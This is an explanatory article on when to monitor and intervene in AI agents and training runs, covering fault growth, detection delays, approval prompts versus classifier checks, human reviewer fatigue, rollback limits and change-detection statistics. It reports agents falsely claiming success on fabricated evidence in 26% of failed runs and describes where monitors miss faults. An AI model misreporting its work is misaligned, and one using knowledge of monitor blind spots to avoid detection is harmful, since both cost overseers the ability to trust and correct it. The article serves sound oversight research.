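# When to intervene in an AI system: monitoring, delay and the cost of acting too early or too late

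## What monitoring and intervention are, and where delay comes from

Monitoring an AI system means reading signals from it while it runs, and intervening means acting to change what it does. The operator has to decide how closely to watch the system and when to step in. Stepping in early may break work that would have succeeded, but if the operator waits, a small fault may become hard or impossible to undo. Many of the available measurements concern agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, calling other software and reading the results.

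Suppose a coding agent is moving an online shop to a new database. At step 5 it assumes that the old database stores prices in euros, when it actually stores them in cents. No command fails, and by step 60 the agent has written the import script, the tax calculation and the tests based on that assumption. The tests pass because they rely on the same assumption as the code. At step 6, the agent could have fixed the error by changing one line. By step 60, someone has to find everything that depends on that line, and changing the code won't correct any invoices the shop has already sent.

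*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real run, in which an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's directory failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent had settled on the wrong directory, and it never went back to check. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site and the software reported that there was no repository there.

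### Which faults grow

An instability is a departure from intended behaviour that grows, spreads or persists unless something corrects it. The mistaken currency unit is an instability within one trajectory, which is the ordered record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations during a single task. A training run becomes unstable when weight updates start to increase the model's error instead of reducing it, and the run diverges. An instability can also spread beyond the system where it began, when an agent passes a faulty instruction to other agents or publishes something false that people act on.

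Most errors in a trajectory do not grow. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators found 381 local errors in 50 failed runs. Excluding the one error per run that caused the failure left 331. The agents later repaired 61.9% of these, while 31.4% persisted to the end and 6.6% were left uncorrected but had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used. Zhao and colleagues also found self-recovery, an agent's correction of its own error without outside help, in 71% of the successful runs they examined.

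An error grows because later steps depend on it. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the most common trigger of failure, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. Every step after such an assumption can be consistent with it, so nothing looks odd. An agent can also correct its own error too late to help. Qi and colleagues use a separate category, "costly resolution", for errors that take the agent more than half of the run to fix, because little budget then remains for the task.

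In the simplest picture of training, each update multiplies a disturbance by a roughly constant factor. The disturbance dies out if the factor is below one, stays the same size if it is one, and grows if it is above one. A sudden rise in a model's error may therefore subside without help or may be the start of divergence, and an operator can have trouble telling which at first.

A fault is harder for its source to correct once it has spread. In 13 of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the fault began with the task itself, mostly because a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted description of the job. The agents that produced the answer never received the real question, so careful work could not have prevented the failure. If a fault spreads outside the system, strangers may have to correct it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes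 a case in which police had to debunk a murder that NewsBreak's AI had invented.

### The parts of the delay

A monitor is a person, program or model that reads signals from a system and may raise an alarm. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm, and response delay is the time from the alarm to the moment the intervention takes effect. Write *t*₀ for the start of the fault, *t*₁ for the first signal, *t*₂ for the moment the monitor reads it, *t*₃ for the alarm, *t*₄ for the decision and *t*₅ for the moment the action takes effect. Then:

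- detection delay = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂)
- response delay = (*t*₄ − *t*₃) + (*t*₅ − *t*₄)

Measurements of these intervals come from different kinds of systems. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents an incident-response layer that checks an agent's steps against written rules and tries to repair any damage. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in large computing infrastructure, and *Agentic RDZ* (2026) describes one that limits interference between users of the radio spectrum. The times below indicate orders of magnitude and can't be added to give a total for any one system.

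| Interval | Example | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault to first signal | Coding agents, Zhao and colleagues | Median fault at step 7, median first sign at about step 16 |
| Signal to reading | A monitor that looks once an hour | Half an hour on average |
| Reading to alarm | Rule check, Xiao and colleagues | 6.9 s for code, 8.6 s for simulated household tasks, 11.7 s for browser tasks |
| Alarm to decision | Diagnosis, *Diviner* | Median 7 minutes to a useful hypothesis, about 15 to a conclusion |
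| Decision to effect | Containment and repair, Xiao and colleagues | 10.5 to 25.9 s |
| Detection to verified effect | Radio interference, *Agentic RDZ* | Median 73.74 s with an agent in the loop; design limit of 200 ms for an automatic reflex |

Most of the delay in responding to a silent fault comes before anyone detects it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one production agent system, reports that detecting such failures took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. In that system, some silent failures lasted for weeks in places where no test ran, and people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system had sent out. An agent's false report can also delay detection. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence.

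Starting an investigation earlier can save more time than speeding up the diagnosis. *Diviner* reports that launching investigations before symptoms crossed the threshold for a formal incident produced results a median of roughly half an hour sooner, which is about twice as long as a typical investigation takes.

A running agent also keeps acting during the delay. If each step takes ten seconds, a fifteen-minute diagnosis spans 90 steps, whereas the median failed run in Zhao and colleagues' data lasted 27. If operators waited for the diagnosis before pausing the agent, the run would often be over already. The median gap between the decisive error and the point after which the agent never recovered was only one step, although 43.9% of errors left three steps or more. Annotators identified that point only by seeing no later recovery, so outside help might still have saved some of these runs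 after it.

The same mismatch also occurs over longer periods. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the term "control lag" for cases where a deployed system changes faster than its operators can assess the changes and adapt their safeguards. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements.

### Checking before an action and reviewing after it

A monitor can read a proposed action before the agent executes it, or read the result afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file change and every shell command. If the user refuses, there is nothing to undo. But harmless actions also have to wait for the user's approval, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that this prevents the user from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, a classifier model instead checks each tool call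 for destructive effects before it runs.

Reviewing an action after it is taken causes less delay than reviewing it beforehand if the agent carries on during the review. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the agent waited for each check, which lengthened safe household tasks from 27.4 to 39.6 seconds and safe browser tasks from 64.8 to 90.6 seconds. They suggest running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent, with a short pause between steps so that an alarm can arrive before the next step.

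Responding faster does not help when an action does all its damage at once. Xiao and colleagues tested their coding agent on 25 categories of risky behaviour and marked repair as inapplicable in 18 of them, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. By contrast, the agent can undo the copying of a file by deleting the copy. For the irreversible categories, the system could only write a rule to block similar plans in future. So an operator who can check only a few actions before they run benefits most from checking the irreversible ones.

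### Human monitoring as a signal detection task

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human monitoring as a signal detection task in which a person gathers cues until the evidence for a fault is strong enough to justify stepping in. The four possible results are catching a fault (a hit), overlooking one (a miss), rightly letting sound work pass, and raising an alarm when there is no fault (a false alarm).

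Signal detection theory distinguishes a monitor's sensitivity, which is how well it can tell faults from sound work, from its criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before raising an alarm. The standard measure of sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of faults caught, *F* is the share of sound cases that set off an alarm, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Lowering the criterion catches more faults and raises more false alarms, but leaves *d*′ unchanged. Raising *d*′ requires better cues or more skill at reading them.

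A monitor can catch a fault only if there are cues to it, and many faults are invisible to anyone who doesn't know what the agent was supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the opening part of each run and asked whether the run was already past saving. The model caught 18.2% of the lost runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements.

Human attention also declines over time. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test of the Claude Code classifier, testers answering approval prompts stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic makes the classifier, so the comparison deserves some caution. The figures leave out how often people blocked safe commands, so they don't show whether tired people notice less danger or just reject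 fewer commands of any kind. Hyrax also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use but reject 39% of plans. That looks more like indifference to small, repeated questions than a general inability to judge the agent's work.

Having a named reviewer is weak evidence that an AI system is under control. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to step in and a means of changing the outcome.

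### Interventions from mild to severe

An intervention is any action meant to change the system's course. A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run or task, and a rollback returns the system to an earlier saved state. Some methods for agents do more than warn but are less drastic than a rollback. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) mentions Wink, which inserts corrective guidance while the agent is working, and DoVer and AgentDebug, which change the step suspected of being faulty and rerun the task from there.

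| Intervention | What it can undo | What it cannot undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Nothing directly; it sends someone to look | Anything the agent does meanwhile |
| Guidance during the run | A wrong assumption, before more work rests on it | Steps already taken |
| Blocking one action | That action, before it has any effect | The error behind it, which may return by another route |
| Pause | Nothing, but further growth stops | Earlier effects and lost time |
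| Correcting an output | The faulty output | Other work that already depends on it |
| Rollback | Every change inside the saved state since the checkpoint, good work included | Messages sent, data leaked, faults older than the checkpoint |
| Shutdown | Nothing, but the system takes no further actions | Past effects, and changes left half finished |
| Retraining or redesign | The cause of a recurring fault | Harm already done |

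Rollback requires knowing where the fault began, which is hard to establish. The diagnostic tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) found the faulty step in 19% to 26% of cases when it lay in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% when it lay in the middle. When the mistake comes early, there is no series of correct steps before it to compare with what follows. An operator who places the fault too late may roll back to a state that already contains it.

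### Late action, needless action and the burden of watching

Intervening late lets a fault grow. Checking more often and intervening on weaker evidence reduces the delay but also causes needless interventions. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent, a fault-free run with 60 checks has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

Whether an intervention helps overall depends on two rates. The recovery rate is the share of would-be failures that it turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. If 40 of 100 runs would fail when left alone, intervening in all 100 with a recovery rate of 30% and a disruption rate of 20% saves 12 runs and makes 12 others fail. The number of successes stays the same, even though the recovery rate is higher than the disruption rate.

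Monitoring takes computing time and attention even if nobody intervenes, and people avoid it when they can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Monitoring may also produce an observer effect, in which it changes the system or the data about it. Reducing any one of these problems tends to make another worse. Fewer checks demand less of the user but lengthen detection delay, and requiring stronger evidence before intervening avoids interrupting sound runs but lets some faults through.

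Theory can be used to calculate how the best moment to act depends on how fast a problem grows and how much harm comes from acting too early or too late, but those quantities must first be measured. Experiments can run the same task with and without an intervention. This gives the most direct evidence of what would otherwise have happened, but usually only for tasks that a researcher can reset. Incident records cover real harm and real delays. Of 695 cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 152 involved a failure that went undetected, 60 a visible failure with no time to stop it, and 42 a failed attempt to stop the system or hand over control. Such records contain little about faults that corrected themselves, and they can't be used to work out how many sound runs an earlier alarm would have spoiled.

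## Theory: how delay raises the cost of correction

Whether an hour's delay matters depends on what the fault does during that hour. Let *x*(*t*) be the size of a fault *t* hours after it starts, such as the number of wrong records in a database, and let *x*₀ be its size at the start. Repairing one unit costs *c*, and each unit does harm *h* for every hour it stays in place. An operator who waits *t* hours instead of correcting the fault at once pays an extra

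*W*(*t*) = *c*[*x*(*t*) − *x*₀] + *h* ∫₀ᵗ *x*(*s*) d*s*

The part with *c* is the change in the repair bill, and the part with *h* is the harm in the meantime.

### Four laws for a fault left alone

If nobody intervenes, a fault can shrink, stay the same size, or grow by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage per hour. Many errors in agents' runs shrink because the agents find and repair them. A wrong figure in a report that nobody uses stays the same size. If a shop sends out wrong invoices at a steady pace, the fault grows linearly. A fault grows exponentially only when it produces more of itself, as when each affected agent passes a faulty instruction on to others. A disturbance in a training run also grows exponentially if every update multiplies it by a factor *r* above one, with a growth rate of ln *r* per update.

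Putting each law into the formula gives the cost of waiting. The numbers below are for 100 wrong records, with *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.02. The decay rate *b* and the growth rate *a* are both 0.1 per hour. The linear fault adds *g* = 10 records per hour, so at first it grows as fast as the exponential one.

| Law | Size after *t* hours | Cost of waiting, *W*(*t*) | 6 h | 24 h | 48 h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
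| Decaying | *x*₀e^(−*bt*) | (*h*/*b* − *c*) *x*₀ (1 − e^(−*bt*)) | −36 | −73 | −79 |
| Constant | *x*₀ | *h* *x*₀ *t* | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Linear | *x*₀ + *gt* | *cgt* + *h*(*x*₀*t* + *gt*²/2) | 76 | 346 | 806 |
| Exponential | *x*₀e^(*at*) | (*c* + *h*/*a*) *x*₀ (e^(*at*) − 1) | 99 | 1,203 | 14,461 |

Waiting for a decaying fault saves money here, because a unit that dies out does total harm *h*/*b* = 0.2, while repairing it would cost 1. If the harm were larger than the repair cost, waiting would cost something, but never more than (*h*/*b* − *c*)*x*₀, however long it lasted. A constant fault costs the same every hour, so an operator can put off the repair until a convenient time. A linear fault costs somewhat more per hour as it grows. The cost of waiting rises steeply only for the exponential fault, where the second day costs about eleven times as much as the first.

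An operator often can't tell early on which growth law a fault follows. After one hour the linear fault in the table has 110 records and the exponential one 110.5. Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021), in *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, describe the same difficulty in epidemics, where people tend to mistake early exponential growth for linear growth. The United Kingdom had 13 confirmed cases on 24 February 2020, 677 two weeks later and 12,647 two weeks after that. The count rose 52-fold in the first fortnight and 19-fold in the second, so the first fortnight's growth rate would have overstated growth in the second.

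### The point of no return

In all four laws, the operator can still repair the fault by paying for its current size. Some systems instead reach a state that sustains itself, so that stopping the original cause no longer helps. A simple model adds a source *s* that feeds the fault and a threshold *M*:

*x*′(*t*) = *s* − *b* *x*(*t*)[1 − *x*(*t*)/*M*]

If the operator stops the source while *x* is below *M*, the fault shrinks to nothing. If *x* is above *M*, the fault keeps growing even after the source is stopped, so the point of no return is the moment when *x* reaches *M*. The system recovers fastest at *x* = *M*/2, where it removes *bM*/4 per hour. A source weaker than that never pushes a small fault past *M*, so waiting may do no lasting damage. With *b* = 0.1 per hour and *M* = 1,000 records, this limit is 25 records per hour.

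Servers show this behaviour in a retry storm. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) explains that a program that gets no answer in time sends its request again. During a traffic spike, these repeated requests add to the load, so more requests time out and are sent again. In the paper's simulation, the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load went down.

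*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that nominally handles 300 requests per second and receives 280 new ones plus 280 repeats. If 300 is also the most it can handle and every request comes twice, the operator must cut new requests below 150 per second to end the overload, even though the server coped with 280 before the spike. Late intervention therefore has to be stronger than the intervention that would have prevented the problem. The paper also cites a study of 22 such self-sustaining failures at 11 organisations, and reports that they account for at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade.

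A system may pass the point of no return some time after it visibly starts to fail, so intervention may still work after a collapse has begun. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016), a mathematical study of collapsing systems such as fish stocks, finds a period in which a system has begun to crash but can still recover if conditions improve. This period is longer when conditions change slowly.

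Reversing a harmful change can also make matters worse. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) distinguishes between cases where reversing a trend rescues the system and cases where the system collapses anyway. It also finds cases where the system survives the original trend and collapses only if the trend is reversed. An operator who rolls back a configuration can't assume that the old settings will be safe in the system's present state.

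The threshold model describes only one way to reach such a point. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that several mathematical structures produce abrupt and irreversible change, and that parts of a system can react at different times and trigger one another. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces self-sustaining failures in computer systems to scheduling that favours the fault over the interactions that would stabilise the system. Designers can therefore sometimes keep a system from getting stuck without removing the underlying fault.

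### Delayed feedback and overcorrection

Many interventions are graded and repeated. A team adjusts a content filter, looks at the result and adjusts it again. Let *x* now be the filter's distance from the right setting, positive if it blocks too little and negative if it blocks too much. Left alone, the deviation grows at rate *a*. The team pushes back with strength *k*, in proportion to a reading that is *τ* hours old, where *τ* is the detection delay plus the response delay:

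*x*′(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *τ*)

Without any delay, the deviation shrinks whenever *k* is larger than *a*. To find how much delay the correction tolerates, try a solution of the form *x* = e^(*λt*), which gives

*λ* = *a* − *k*e^(−*λτ*)

The deviation dies out if every solution *λ* has a negative real part. At *τ* = 0 the only solution is *a* − *k*, which is negative. As the delay increases, the system stays stable until a solution reaches the imaginary axis, where *λ* = i*ω*. Separating the real and imaginary parts at that moment gives

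*a* = *k* cos *ωτ*  and  *ω* = *k* sin *ωτ*

Squaring and adding these two equations gives *ω* = √(*k*² − *a*²), and the equation for *a* gives *ωτ* = arccos(*a*/*k*). The largest stable delay is therefore

*τ*ₘₐₓ = arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²)

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves that this limit is below 1/*a* for every *k*. If *φ* = arccos(*a*/*k*), the limit equals (1/*a*) × *φ*/tan *φ*, which is less than 1/*a* because tan *φ* is larger than *φ* between 0 and 90 degrees. A stronger correction increases *φ* and so lowers the limit. The deviation doubles every 0.69/*a* hours when left alone, so 1/*a* is about 1.44 doubling times.

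With *a* = 0.1 per hour, the deviation doubles about every 7 hours and the ceiling is 10 hours:

| Correction strength *k* (per hour) | Time to halve the deviation with no delay | Largest stable delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11 | 69 h | 9.4 h |
| 0.2 | 6.9 h | 6.0 h |
| 0.5 | 1.7 h | 2.8 h |
| 1.0 | 0.8 h | 1.5 h |

A gentle correction takes days to work, but it still works when the readings are almost 10 hours old. A strong correction works quickly if the readings are fresh but fails if they are a few hours old.

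Suppose the filter starts 100 units off and the delay is 4 hours. By the time the first correction takes effect, the deviation has grown to 149. With *k* = 0.5, it falls to zero at about hour 7. But the correction then in force is based on a reading from hour 3, when the filter was 135 units off, so it pushes the filter past zero. By around hour 12, the filter is about 260 units off in the other direction, and the next overshoot is even larger. With *k* = 0.2 and the same delay, the first overshoot is about 40 units and later swings get smaller. Correcting harder is the wrong response when a problem persists because of the delay, though it may be tempting.

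Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) show the same effect in *Early warning signals for loss of control*. Their controller follows its target almost perfectly until they add a slow actuator. The unchanged controller then amplifies the deviations it should remove. They also cite the accident report on Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which went into an uncontrolled descent shortly after take-off in January 2021. The report attributed the loss of control to accumulated faults and to control systems that overcompensated and reacted late.

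With a ceiling of 1/*a*, a team that spent about 15 minutes investigating before each adjustment, as long as a typical diagnosis in *Diviner*, could not stabilise a deviation that doubled faster than about every 10 minutes, whatever *k* it chose. The team would have to shorten the delay, slow the growth or use a different kind of correction.

Kunisch and Rodrigues instead base the correction on a prediction of where the system will be when the correction arrives, which counters the delay if the operator knows its length and has a good model of the system. Other control rules don't remove the difficulty altogether. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) notes that for unstable systems, there is a limit to the extra delay that any linear controller can tolerate if its rules don't change over time. A shutdown avoids overcorrection because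 it doesn't require choosing the right size of correction, but it also ends any useful work the system was doing.

### The argument for acting early

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for robust intervention "may decline over time". In ordinary regulation, stronger evidence of harm justifies stronger measures. In a system where harm spreads from part to part, they argue, the strongest measures may make most sense while the evidence is still thin, because those measures may no longer work once the evidence is complete. They add that the downsides of delay are often multiplicative in such systems, whereas those of acting early are often linear. Their example of early action is to require more safeguards when interim test results show that a model has dangerous capabilities, without waiting for the final results.

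This argument comes from Malcai and Shur-Ofry, who propose an "inverse proportionality test" for courts reviewing pandemic measures. Closing a border, for example, stops new infections from arriving but does nothing about those already inside. Suppose five infected people enter a country each day and each existing case produces 0.2 new cases per day, roughly a doubling time of three to four days. With 13 cases in the country, arrivals account for 66% of new infections. With 677 cases they account for 3.6%, and with 12,647 for 0.2%. Closing the border therefore loses nearly all its effect within four weeks, while its cost stays the same.

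An intervention that stops exponential growth remains worthwhile at any stage, because a larger fault has more growth left to prevent. Exponential growth alone therefore doesn't produce this result. The case for acting weakens if the intervention only blocks the source, if the fault has already reached nearly everything it can reach, or if the system has passed a point of no return. Correcting a constant fault does as much good per hour tomorrow as today. If the fault is decaying, the argument for early action fails, because it spends effort on a repair that would have happened anyway.

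Malcai and Shur-Ofry restrict their test to risks that multiply, threaten a whole system and spread quickly. They compare Greece and Spain, which began with similar case numbers. Greece imposed a full lockdown within two weeks and had fewer than a hundred daily cases after 30 days, while Spain tightened its measures gradually and had tens of thousands. The comparison is suggestive, but two countries can differ in many other ways, so it can't show how much of the gap came from timing.

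### The argument for waiting

Waiting can reveal that a problem is harmless, and it lets the operator choose a different response later. Malcai and Shur-Ofry report that critics of pandemic restrictions made this case when they called for more reliable data before drastic measures. Kolt and colleagues report a related objection that precaution in general gives up the benefits of new technology without weighing them against the risk.

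The four laws put a limit on how long this argument holds. Suppose an intervention costs *D* in disrupted work, and with probability *p* the fault will go away by itself without doing harm. Acting now costs *D* for certain, plus the repair of the fault at its starting size if it is real. Waiting *T* hours until the answer is clear adds *W*(*T*) if the fault is real, but avoids *D* if it isn't. Leaving out the cost of repairing a harmless fault, waiting is cheaper on average when

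*W*(*T*) < *D* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.6 and the costs from the earlier table, the longest worthwhile wait depends heavily on the law:

| If the fault is real, it is | Longest wait, *D* = 200 | Longest wait, *D* = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decaying | No limit | No limit |
| Constant | 150 h | 300 h |
| Linear | 21 h | 38 h |
| Exponential | 12.5 h | 18 h |
| Constant, with a 1% chance per hour of an irreversible loss of 5,000 | 6 h | 12 h |

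If a needless intervention does twice as much harm, it is worth waiting twice as long before acting on a constant fault, but only about 5 hours longer on one that grows exponentially. A small chance of irreversible loss matters even more, cutting the worthwhile wait for a constant fault from 150 hours to 6. An operator therefore needs to consider what the fault could trigger as well as how fast it is growing.

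The information must also be able to change the decision. Malcai and Shur-Ofry describe a study of more than 3,000 people who trained at a gym in Oslo in May 2020. The researchers found no infections and concluded that gyms were safe under good hygiene, but Oslo had almost no new cases at the time, so the result was weak evidence about the risk during an outbreak. Monitoring an AI system for a week has the same weakness if the conditions that would trigger the fault never arise during that week.

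A reversible intervention, such as a pause, can allow time for diagnosis without letting the fault grow. In the example with *p* = 0.6, suppose a reliable diagnosis takes 12 hours. Waiting for it without pausing the system adds an expected cost of 111 if a real fault would grow exponentially, and about 10 if it would stay constant. Pausing is worthwhile if 12 hours of lost work cost less than that. When the aim is to keep options open, a pause is therefore often better than either immediate shutdown or continued operation, provided that it stops the damage.

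### Assumptions and missing measurements

These models reduce a fault to one number and assume it grows at a fixed rate. They also assume the operator reads that number correctly, which leaves out noisy signals and false alarms. The feedback model needs a quantity that can be too high or too low, so it suits traffic levels and filter settings better than deleted files or leaked data. The costs in the examples are illustrative.

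The growth rate is easy to estimate from two counts of the fault, since *a* = ln(*x*₂/*x*₁)/(*t*₂ − *t*₁), but such counts are rare for AI systems. Zhao and colleagues recorded the step where an agent went wrong and the step where the first sign appeared, but those times don't show how quickly later work came to depend on the error. For whole deployments, Sienicki and Sienicki write that no common scale yet exists for comparing an AI system's capabilities with its operators' capacity to control it, and they set no numerical boundary for adequate control. They add that a slow response doesn't have to cause failure, because a developer can postpone a deployment until the safeguards are ready.

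Researchers have seldom measured the point of no return either, and warning signs don't necessarily reveal how close it is. Van Beers and colleagues flew a drone with increasingly damaged propellers. It flew almost normally at 10% damage, occasionally lost control at 15% and could not fly stably at 30%. A system nearing instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so successive readings become more alike. In random comparisons between damaged and undamaged propellers, successive rotor speed readings were more alike with damage 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%. This signal showed that stability was declining, but not how much more damage the drone could take.

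The most direct way to find the point after which correcting an AI agent no longer works would be to restore copies of the same faulty run, correct each at a different step and see which still succeed. Experiments that compare early with late correction partly measure how timing affects success.

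## Theory: how often to look and when to raise an alarm

The delay models leave out noise in a monitor's readings. An agent doing sound work still runs some commands that fail, and an agent that has gone wrong still completes many steps correctly. The theory of quickest change detection accounts for this noise by treating the readings as following one probability distribution while the system is sound and another after a fault starts at an unknown time. After each reading, a rule determines whether to raise an alarm or wait for the next reading. The goal is to find the rule with the shortest detection delay at a given rate of false alarms.

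### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a monitor scores every step of an agent's run. While the work is sound, the scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After a fault starts, the average rises to 1 and the spread stays the same. A single score is weak evidence of a fault, because 16% of scores are above 1 when the work is sound and half are below 1 after a fault starts.

The Shewhart control chart, an early method from factory quality control, raises an alarm when a single reading passes a limit. Keeping false alarms to one per 1,000 readings requires a limit of 3.09 here. Only 1.8% of faulty readings exceed that, so the chart takes about 55 readings on average to detect the fault.

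In 1954 E. S. Page, a Cambridge statistician, proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings. His cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, has three steps:

1. Convert each reading *x* into a log-likelihood ratio, *ℓ*(*x*) = ln[*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)], where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the probability densities of sound and faulty readings. The ratio is positive if the reading is more typical of a fault. For a shift from 0 to 1, *ℓ*(*x*) = *x* − 0.5.
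2. Add it to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it would become negative: *W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*(*x*ₙ)), starting from *W*₀ = 0.
3. Raise an alarm when *W*ₙ reaches a threshold *b*.

In this example, the fault starts at the fourth reading:

| Reading | *x* | *ℓ*(*x*) | *W* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
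| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

During sound work *ℓ* averages −0.5, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once the fault has started, *ℓ* averages +0.5 and the total climbs. Without the reset, a long sound period would build up a large negative total, and a later fault would have to cancel it before triggering the alarm.

That average after the fault, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information one reading carries about the fault. Call it *I*. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, give the delay when false alarms are rare. If *α* is the number of false alarms per reading, a threshold of *b* = ln(1/*α*) leads to

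delay ≈ ln(1/*α*) / *I*

For a shift from 0 to 1 with unit variance, *I* = 0.5. If we allow one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the delay is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 readings. If we allow one per 10,000, it is 9.2/0.5, or about 18. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds fewer than five readings to the delay.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a related rule on the same shift. Cutting the chance of an alarm before the fault from 0.56% to 0.056% raised the average delay from 13.9 to 18.6 readings, close to the predicted increase.

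The size of the shift matters much more, because *I* is half its square:

| Shift, in standard deviations | *I* | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 | Delay at one per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

A signal that separates sound from faulty work twice as well cuts the delay to a quarter. Lowering the threshold is a poor substitute because it causes more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a series shifts by only 0.1 at reading 500. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 readings after the shift, but with a threshold of 1 it raises a false alarm at reading 112.

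### Average delay and worst-case delay

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev assumed that the operator knows how often faults start. Suppose each reading has a chance *ρ* of being the first faulty one, and let *p*ₙ be the probability, after *n* readings, that a fault has started. Before the next reading this rises to *q* = *p*ₙ + (1 − *p*ₙ)*ρ*, because a fault may just have begun. Bayes' rule then gives

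*p*ₙ₊₁ = *q*e^(*ℓ*(*x*)) / (*q*e^(*ℓ*(*x*)) + 1 − *q*)

With *ρ* = 1% and *p*₀ = 0, readings of 1.5, 2.1 and 0.9 raise the probability that the fault has occurred to 2.7%, then 16%, then 23%. Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when this probability reaches a fixed threshold. It has the shortest average delay of all rules with the same limit on the chance of an alarm before the fault.

Operators of a new system rarely know *ρ*, and Gary Lorden's 1971 formulation doesn't need it. Lorden measured false alarms by the average number of readings until one occurs in a sound system. He then looked for the rule that minimises the worst-case delay over all possible starting times and sequences of earlier readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that with this measure of false alarms no rule is fastest for every starting time, so a criterion such as the worst case is necessary.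 Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rare. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal at any false alarm rate, according to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022).

Both formulations suit faults whose harm grows steadily with the delay. If the harm becomes irreversible after *N* readings, the operator needs a high chance of an alarm within those *N*, which a short average delay may not provide. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* raises this objection for changes that last only a short time. In the extreme case, an alarm is useful only at the first faulty reading, and Xie and colleagues report that a Shewhart chart is then optimal. A check before an agent deletes files is such a case, because it has to judge that one action and evidence from later steps would come too late.

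### The interval between checks

CUSUM takes readings as they arrive, but many checks cost money or interrupt the work, so the operator has to choose how often to make them. Suppose each check costs *c*, including any disturbance it causes. Faults start at a rate of *λ* per hour, and each causes a loss of *L* per hour until a check finds it. Checks every *T* hours cost *c*/*T* per hour. A fault is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so it stays undetected for *T*/2 hours on average, and faults cost *λLT*/2 per hour. The total is

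*C*(*T*) = *c*/*T* + *λLT*/2

The slope of this curve is −*c*/*T*² + *λL*/2. Setting it to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λL*))

If a check costs $20, a fault starts once every 200 hours and each fault loses $50 per hour, then *T* = √(40/0.25), or about 12.6 hours. At that interval, checks and undetected faults each cost about $1.58 per hour, for a total of $3.16. Checking twice as often or half as often raises the total by only 25%, so rough estimates are good enough. If each check also disrupts $60 worth of work, *c* rises to $80 and the best interval doubles to about 25 hours.

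The formula assumes that every check finds any fault present. If a check finds a fault only with probability *q*, the average time undetected becomes *T*(1/*q* − 1/2). With *q* = 50%, the best interval falls from 12.6 to 7.3 hours. This holds only if each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. If nothing the monitor sees indicates the fault, more frequent checks will miss it too.
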